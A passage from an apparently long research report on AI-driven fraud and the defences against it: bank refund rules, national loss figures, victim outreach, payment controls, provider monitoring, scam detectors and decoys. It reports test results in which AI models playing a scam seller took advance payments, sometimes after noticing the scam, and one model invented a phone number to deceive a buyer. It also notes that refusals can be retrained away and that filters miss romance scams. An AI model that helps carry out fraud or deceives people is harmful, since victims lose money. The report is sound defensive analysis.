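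To compare losses before and after the rule on the same basis, Frontier Economics included only those reported within six months. This covers about 80% of the money lost before the rule but misses many slow frauds, including romance and investment scams. Cheap automated conversation should matter most in these frauds, so the evaluation is least informative about the cases relevant to forecasting AI-driven fraud.

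Offenders adapted, partly by moving to payments the rule doesn't cover. Losses to international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. Scam payments to cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though they had been growing since before the policy. The number of domestic scam payments increased again in mid-2025, mainly in low-value frauds, and some offenders seem to have split one large payment into several small ones. The earlier prediction was that AI would make small sums worth pursuing. Bank controls aimed at large payments would also lead to smaller losses, so smaller losses alone are no longer good evidence of automation.

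The balance of costs and benefits depends on how much of this displacement the rule caused.

| Item | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in covered losses | 73 |
| Banks' extra costs for prevention, claims and reporting | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Further benefit if slowly reported scams fell equally | 18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
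| **Net benefit after both adjustments** | **−4 to 8** |

Refunds aren't in the table because they move a loss from the victim to the banks without removing it. Victims got back 65% of their losses, up from 54%. The payments regulator puts the share at 88%, but counts only claims that the rule covers (PSR, 2026). Frontier Economics considers its estimate conservative because fraud would probably have grown without the policy.

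A common objection is that refunds make customers careless. Banks have refused only 3% of claims for lack of care, and Frontier Economics found no evidence that customers became less cautious. But only 24% of consumers knew about the policy in January 2025, so these findings are weak evidence of how people would behave if they expected a refund.

Australia spreads responsibility more widely. Its Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025, provides for duties on banks, phone companies and digital platforms, with possible compensation when a firm fails to meet them. Unlike the British rule, this could give platforms a reason to reject fraudulent adverts they profit from. But the framework can't yet explain any change in losses. The Australian consumer group Consumer Action complained in *Wrong direction*, its statement on the 2025 figures, that the framework was still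 "gathering dust".

### Reading national totals

Governments often cite falling losses as evidence that their measures work. In Singapore, scam cases fell by 27.6% in 2025 and losses by 17.9%, from S$1,112 million to S$913 million, according to the Singapore Police Force's *Annual Scam and Cybercrime Brief 2025*. But just four cases had accounted for S$238 million of the 2024 losses, as the Singapore Police Force's *Five Things You Should Know about the Annual Scams and Cybercrime Brief* (2025) shows. That is more than the entire fall of S$199 million. Leaving out those four cases would turn the fall into a rise of about 4%. (A fair comparison would also leave out the largest cases of 2025.)

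The fall in the number of cases is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on a few huge losses. The first half of 2026 also looks more like a real improvement. Cases fell by another 14.4%, losses by 17.9% and cases of at least S$100,000 by 24.5%. Losses from business email compromise, however, nearly tripled to S$57 million. Because so many measures were in force at once, we can't tell which helped.

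In Australia, reported losses rose by 7.8% in 2025 to A$2.18 billion but were still 29.7% below their peak, according to the ACCC's *Continued action critical to combat fraud*. These figures imply that reported losses in 2024 were about 35% below the peak, whereas Singapore's losses rose by 71% that year. The contrast makes it more plausible that the National Anti-Scam Centre and its partners contributed to Australia's decline, because a worldwide decline in fraud can't explain why the two countries differed. Losses reported to Scamwatch, the Australian reporting service, fell by 17% in the first quarter of 2026, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre's *Thousands of scam websites taken down*, but one quarter is too short to establish a new trend.

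### Contacting victims during a fraud

Investigators may still be able to prevent further payments after a victim has made the first. In 2024 the FBI began Operation Level Up, which looks for victims of ongoing cryptocurrency investment frauds. Agents trace the proceeds of known frauds back through the public record of transactions, identify the people who sent money and phone them. Ward (2025), in *FBI tries new tack to thwart crypto crimes*, reports that three-quarters of those they reached had not realised they were being defrauded.

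The IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* reports that by April 2026 the FBI had notified almost 9,000 people and saved them an estimated $562 million, or about $62,000 each. The estimate has to include payments that people never made. Texas Border Business reports that one person had planned to invest another $1 million and a second had intended to sell her home to invest $500,000, and that both stopped after the FBI called.

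Such cases show that a call can prevent a very large loss, but a total based on victims' plans is probably too high. Without a call, some people would have failed to raise the money, become suspicious or heard from their bank. Others may tell an agent they will stop and then carry on. FOX 26 Houston's *Operation Level Up* notes that some victims keep dealing with offenders after reporting them. If only half of the $562 million would have gone to offenders without the calls, the operation still saved $281 million.

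The FBI could measure the effect of its calls without refusing help to anyone. When agents identify more people than they can phone in a day, they could phone them in random order. Payments made by people still waiting would show what those already phoned would have done without a call. Many of these payments are visible on the public ledger.

Singapore's police make a similar claim for text messages. In the first half of 2026, they and partner banks alerted more than 9,180 victims and reported preventing S$99.5 million in losses, or about S$10,800 per person. The median loss in all scam cases was S$1,350. The police may have reached people who were about to lose unusually large sums, but the gap is a reason to ask how they calculated the total.

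Langton, DeLiema and colleagues (2026), in *Calling all fraud fighters!*, avoided this problem by observing what people did. They ran a trial with American postal inspectors, who normally return intercepted payments with a sticker that gives no explanation. They randomly assigned households that had sent such payments either to this usual treatment or to several different mailings that explained how scams work and encouraged people to become "fraud fighters". The trial involved 2,253 households in all, including some that received only a single letter.

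For the next four months, inspectors watched for new payments in the mail. The campaign reduced the share of households that paid again by five percentage points (p = 0.029). Langton and DeLiema (2025) describe this in *The effectiveness of a Fraud Fighter counter-messaging campaign* as a 22% lower risk, which implies a fall from about 23% to 18%. The p-value implies that the true reduction could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 9.5 points. Inspectors could see only mailed payments, but this applied equally to both groups.

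The 22% is a better guide to what written contact can achieve than any estimate of money saved. A phone call from a trained agent may achieve more because the agent can answer the victim's objections, but it costs much more. Level Up remains small. Its estimated savings between January 2025 and April 2026 come to about $220 million a year, or 3% of the cryptocurrency investment losses reported to the FBI in 2025.

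Offenders imitate this kind of help too. ASIS International reports that the FBI's complaint centre received more than 10,500 complaints in 2025 about fraudsters who promised to recover lost money, with losses of $1.4 billion. Some of these fraudsters had posed as the centre's staff. Cloned voices and automated calls could make the imitation cheaper, so genuine agents give people a way to verify who they are and never ask for money.

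### Comparing the defences

An example with invented numbers shows how these controls combine. An offender contacts one million people, and 1% reply. Of those who reply, 10% come to trust the offender, and 20% of that group pay, which makes 200 victims. Now suppose AI doubles the share who come to trust the offender.

| | Replies | People who trust the offender | People who lose money |
|---|---|---|---|
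| Before AI | 10,000 | 1,000 | 200 |
| AI doubles the trusting share | 10,000 | 2,000 | 400 |
| Filters also cut replies by a fifth | 8,000 | 1,600 | 320 |
| Banks stop half the payments instead | 10,000 | 2,000 | 200 |
| Both controls | 8,000 | 1,600 | 160 |

Because the rates at each stage multiply, halving replies would help as much as halving payments. Payment controls do better in the table only because the cut assumed for them is larger. A better reason to favour them is that offenders find them harder to offset. An offender who loses a fifth of replies can make up for it by contacting 1.25 million people instead of one million, which costs very little. Replacing bank accounts is slower and riskier. In a trial in Singapore, police gave banks details of known scam accounts, and for each one the banks found at least one more that nobody had reported.

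Payment controls also depend less on how persuasive the offender is. A bank can see that an account is two days old, has a different name from the expected payee or has received money from other victims, and the offender can't change those facts by talking to the victim. If AI tripled the trusting share instead of doubling it, a control that stopped half the payments would prevent 300 losses instead of 200. The receiving bank is in an especially strong position because it can freeze the money without persuading the victim, but it has to act quickly. In Britain, victims' banks recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims.

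This independence breaks down when a control relies on the victim's answers. For example, offenders coach victims to tell the bank that a payment is for building work, and an AI agent could stay in touch with the victim while the bank asks questions. Suppose offenders coach half of the 400 people, and the bank stops only 10% of the coached people's payments but 50% of the others. It would stop 120 payments instead of 200, and 280 people would lose money.

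Other ways to pay also weaken the control. If a quarter of the 200 people whose payments the bank stopped then sent cash or cryptocurrency, there would be 250 victims instead of 200. An assessor who counted only bank transfers would still report that the control had halved fraud. The right measure is the total that the same people lose by any payment method.

The chain also assumes that each victim pays only once, so it leaves out the benefit of contacting victims during a fraud. Suppose each of the 400 victims would otherwise make four equal payments. If investigators found a quarter of them after the first payment and persuaded half of those to stop, they would prevent 150 of the 1,600 payments, or about 9% of losses. A survey of prevalence would not show this reduction, because there would still be 400 victims.

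## Limiting misuse at the AI provider and detecting automated scams

A company that runs an AI model can see the conversation while the fraud is under way, whereas a bank sees only the payment. The company can refuse requests, require the model to disclose that it is an AI, filter messages, watch for patterns across an account and ban users. These controls don't apply to an offender who downloads a model and runs it privately.

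### What a provider can see and do

OpenAI's *Romance-baiting scam* (2025) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, apparently run from Cambodia, that the company banned. The operators mostly used the model to translate chats between Chinese and Japanese or English, and sometimes to write replies in the voice of a young woman. These chats let OpenAI follow the fraud from public comments about golf to affectionate private messages, a fake investment and excuses for blocking withdrawals. If the senior staff who extract the money also use the model to translate, the provider can see that stage too. Some messages mentioned transactions of thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not see whether anyone had paid. It shared its findings with other companies and the authorities.

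| Measure | Stage it can reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing requests | Any stage at which the request reveals the fraud | Friendly conversation gives no reason to refuse |
| Disclosing that the model is an AI | Trust-building | No effect when a person copies out the model's text |
| Filtering single messages | Extraction, and pretexts that open with threats | Harmless-looking messages pass |
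| Watching patterns across an account | Every stage for which the offender uses the model | Offenders can spread their work over many accounts |
| Banning users | Every conversation the account is running | Offenders can open new accounts or switch provider |

### Refusals and disclosure

In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models for help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. An automated grader judged that 5.6% of the responses contained material an offender could use immediately. The models helped more when the prompts concealed their criminal purpose. Mai and colleagues concluded that the information the models provided was of relatively little help to offenders.

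Squire found current models much more likely to hold the conversation itself. In the simulated marketplace scam, 61% of the 1,200 conversations ended with the buyer paying in advance. The two results are compatible because a request for advice on fraud looks criminal, while a request for a delivery fee looks like ordinary selling. Squire's result matters more for cost forecasts because established fraud groups already have the expertise and mainly need labour.

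The table shows six of the ten models, each of which played the seller in 120 conversations.

| Model | Refused, or warned the buyer | Buyer paid in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 120 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 7 | 25 |
| Muse Spark | 55 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 78 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol Pro | 0 | 90 |
| Kimi K3 | 13 | 99 |

Refusal rates alone would be misleading, because Opus and GPT both refused rarely or never, but Opus usually let the buyer pay on delivery, so its buyers paid in advance far less often than GPT's. Recognising the scam did not reliably prevent it. In 133 conversations, the model acting as the seller identified a possible scam in its reasoning or messages and took the payment anyway.

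Newer models are therefore not always safer. One strict provider can't protect the public alone, because an offender can use another model if Grok refuses to help. Four of the ten models cost less than half a cent per simulated payment.

Safeguards meant to make a model disclose that it is an AI also failed when Gressel and colleagues tested them. Even a reliable safeguard would protect only people who talk to the model directly. If a compound worker pastes a chatbot's replies into a chat, a victim who asks whether the sender is an AI is asking the worker, so the safeguard would have no effect.

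### Filters that judge single messages

Gressel and colleagues tested three filters that developers use to screen messages: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective. They had a language model write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days with 30 to 50 turns a day. Experts in these scams reviewed 40% of the dialogues. All 250 included only contact and trust-building, so nobody asked for money.

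The three filters flagged 2.0%, 18.8% and 1.6% of the dialogues, but always for irrelevant reasons. One filter, for example, classified a fond remark about the victim's awkwardness as harassment. The researchers therefore put the detection rate at 0% for all three. Each message is harmless by itself, and the fraud is in a pattern that develops over days, such as invented troubles, signs of wealth and talk of a shared future. Llama Guard did flag 98% of fake tax demands and 76% of online-shopping scams, where single messages contain threats or suspicious requests.

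Length alone could explain much of the difference between the 18.8% and the 0.4% of ordinary chats that the same filter flagged, because a filter has many more chances to make a mistake in a dialogue with hundreds of turns. The difference therefore may not show that flags raised for the wrong reasons are still useful as a warning sign.

### Detectors that read the whole conversation

Later detectors do better by keeping track of the conversation. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes one such system. After three messages, it summarises the conversation, rates the threat and decides whether a scam is developing, then updates the summary every two to five messages. It flagged all 83 conversations in a collection of real romance frauds, typically by the sixth turn, although half of the conversations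 ran to 469 turns or more. In a second test with eight kinds of scam, it caught 126 of 128 scams and wrongly flagged 4 of 150 other conversations.

These results probably overstate how well it would work on a dating app. The romance collection contained no genuine courtships, so a detector that flagged every affectionate stranger would also have scored 83 out of 83. Most of the 150 harmless conversations came from general research collections, and Adnan and colleagues wrote only 15 to resemble scams. On *PreScam* (2026), a benchmark built from 11,573 real scam conversations, models picked up some cues but struggled to track how the risk escalated from turn to turn. Neither study retested the three filters on the original 250 dialogues, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

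### Why most alarms would be false

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a detector catches 90% of the fraudulent ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The table shows the results for a million conversations.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Genuine | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |

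Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms (0.9%) are correct. For half of them to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about 1 in 11,000 genuine conversations. In the second test by Adnan and colleagues, 97% of alarms were correct because nearly half of the conversations were scams. With the same error rates, about 0.4% of alarms would be correct if 1 in 10,000 conversations were a scam.

Human review of every alarm would be too expensive. At five minutes each, the 10,089 alarms would take 840 hours to review, or more than nine hours per fraudulent conversation found. At the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, finding each one would cost $323. In the worked example based on Herley's model, about 1 in 42 of an offender's conversations ended in payment when people conducted them, so review would cost about $13,600 for each loss it could prevent. With cheap automated conversation, the share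 falls to 1 in 650 and the cost rises to about $210,000.

Combining signals from many conversations makes the alarms far more reliable. Suppose that each account has 20 conversations, 1 account in 10,000 is fraudulent, and the provider investigates an account only when the detector has flagged at least five of its conversations. If errors are independent, about 1.4 in a million genuine accounts would reach five flags, so about 99% of the accounts investigated would be fraudulent. Even if the detector caught only half of the fraudulent conversations, more than 99% of fraudulent accounts would still reach five flags.

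The detector's errors are not independent, because some honest people repeatedly do things that look suspicious. A novelist may write about many seductive strangers, and a translator may handle other people's love letters. If the detector flagged half of the conversations of 1 genuine user in 1,000, about 1,000 such accounts would reach five flags for every 100 fraudulent ones, so only 9% of the accounts investigated would be fraudulent. Providers therefore need evidence that honest use rarely produces, such as several accounts directing different people to the same fake trading platform.

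### Models that no provider monitors

A provider can't ban someone who downloads an open-weight model and runs it on private hardware, and that person can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Mai and colleagues tested two open-weight models retrained this way and found ready-to-use material in 22.5% of their responses, four times the overall rate. Some open-weight models will deceive without being retrained. Kimi K3 was the only model that regularly persuaded Squire's wariest simulated buyer, often by inventing a phone number when the buyer asked for proof of identity.

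This is a strong objection to relying on providers, particularly since *Cheap Date?* found in simulations that medium-sized open models were good enough to run romance scams. But provider controls still have some value. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that compound workers had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance, so the expectation of monitoring can affect which tools offenders choose. Many users also reach open models through hosting companies, as Squire did, and those companies could watch for patterns across accounts.

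Forecasters should assume that provider safeguards make automated fraud more expensive and less convenient for offenders, but should not assume that they prevent it. Defences that work whichever model the offender uses, such as payment controls, become more important as open models improve.

### Assistants that judge a message for the user

An AI assistant can also help the person receiving the messages, whether the offender uses a monitored model, an open one or no AI at all. It can read messages in encrypted apps that the service itself cannot read. For example, *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) describes a chatbot that assigns messages from the LINE app to stages of romance fraud based on Whitty's model.

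In *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)*, Tan, See and Kok (2025) tested two kinds of help with 78 people, who judged whether short conversations were scams (half were). The first displayed a scam score and predicted what a scammer would write next. If the real reply resembled the prediction, the user had reason to be suspicious. People without help were right 89.6% of the time, and people with help 95.2%. Most of the gain came from fake job offers, which only 64% of unaided participants recognised.

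The researchers wrote the predictions by paraphrasing the actual replies and set the scores knowing which conversations were scams, so the gain is what a perfect assistant might achieve. The second kind of help used explanations written by a real model and did not improve accuracy (93.5% with help, 95.1% without). However, unaided participants were already so accurate on those conversations that the test could hardly have detected a benefit.

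Tan and colleagues also report that people under 25, who were worse at spotting fake job offers, were the least likely to find the predictions helpful. The standard errors in their results imply that only one person under 25 received the predictions, so this is very weak evidence that the people most at risk reject help, though the idea is plausible.

False alarms are much less of a problem when people ask for a check, because they usually ask about messages that already seem odd. If 1 in 10 of the conversations they submit is fraudulent, about 80% of alarms would be correct at the error rates Adnan and colleagues measured. But a victim who trusts the offender has no reason to ask. An assistant that checks every conversation automatically would reach that victim, but most of its alarms would be false.

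### Decoys that occupy or study scammers

A decoy poses as a potential victim to waste an offender's time or learn how the fraud works. People have done this by hand for years, and language models can now do it at scale. *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluated a decoy system that engaged real scammers for five months, and *The Imitation Game* (2025) used decoys to study 53 sellers of illicit services on Telegram.

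*Victim as a Service* (Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues, 2025) describes Chatterbox, a system designed to converse with scammers who run slow frauds such as romance baiting. It ran 37 fake personas on the social networks Truth Social and Bluesky and waited for scammers to write. In seven weeks, 4,725 scammer accounts made contact, and the system engaged 568 of them. Excluding brief exchanges, the conversations lasted 7.8 days on average, and the longest lasted 46 days. The language model cost about $2 a day at peak use, excluding the cost of the staff who approved sensitive steps.

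Scammers sent the decoys about 21,000 messages. If each message took a worker one minute at $5.47 an hour, the decoys cost offenders about $1,900 in labour.

*The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models a scammer who tries to work out whether each contact is a decoy and gives up when too suspicious. In the model, scamming became unprofitable when decoys made up about 55% to 60% of contacts. This figure is not a policy target, because the model includes only decoys and people who might pay, and its payoffs are mostly assumptions.

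Herley's model shows how the threshold depends on the cost of a conversation. In the worked example, an offender using human labour makes about $420,000 per million people contacted. If each decoy wastes $20, erasing that profit would take about 21,000 decoys, or 58% of the offender's conversations. When a conversation costs $0.20, the profit is $1.84 million, and erasing it would take 9.2 million decoys, or 93% of conversations. If each decoy conversation also costs its operator $0.20, defenders would have to spend as much as the offender's entire profit. That makes wasting an automated scammer's time a poor use of money, even though offenders would become choosier before their profit reached zero, which would spare some victims.

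*Your Token Is Gone* (2026) proposes raising the cost of running automated scammers by getting their models to consume more text. In the worked example, a tenfold rise in cost, from $0.20 to $2, would reduce the number of victims only from 985 to 818 per million.

Decoys are more useful for finding the accounts where offenders receive money, because those accounts are scarce. In the model by Satyam and colleagues, cheaper conversation made scammers more patient, so they revealed payment details to more of the decoys. In all 16 simulated campaigns, decoys exposed the offender's 50 accounts before the defenders ran out of identities. Unlike real offenders, however, the simulated offender could not recruit replacements.

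Chatterbox shows how slow the work is. Only 2.9% of its conversations yielded a cryptocurrency address and 3.7% a Cash App account, typically after 70 or more messages. *Beyond the Prank* (2026), a study of people who bait technical-support scammers, notes that the wider effect of baiting is hard to quantify. A bank could measure this effect by counting the reported accounts it had not already identified and adding up the money it froze in them.

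### Privacy objections

Monitoring by a provider exposes innocent people's private conversations. In the example above, reviewers would read roughly 111 genuine conversations for every fraudulent one they found. Defenders of monitoring can reply that software does most of the reading, and that investigating only accounts with several flags spares nearly everyone else. That reply holds only if the provider limits what its staff see and gives users a way to appeal.

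An assistant needs access to intimate messages, including those from the other person in the chat, who has not agreed to share them. Adnan and colleagues argue for open-weight models because an organisation can run them without sending conversations to an outside AI company, whose rules on keeping data may change. But their system's main model has 671 billion parameters, far too many for a phone, so most users would still have to trust whoever ran the server. A smaller model on the user's device would protect privacy better, if it proved accurate enough.

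Decoys deceive people who have not consented to being studied, and some of those people may be innocent. Spokoyny and colleagues reply that Chatterbox never contacts anyone first and does not pursue anyone who stops writing, and that a human had to approve the first ten exchanges with each person. Staff ended any conversation that did not look like a scam, and the researchers did not try to identify anyone. An ethics board accepted these safeguards and judged the risk minimal.

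The people writing to a decoy may themselves be victims. Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers face violence when they miss their quotas, so a decoy that wastes a worker's week could get that worker punished. This is another reason to use decoys to find payment accounts and to end each conversation once the decoy has found one.
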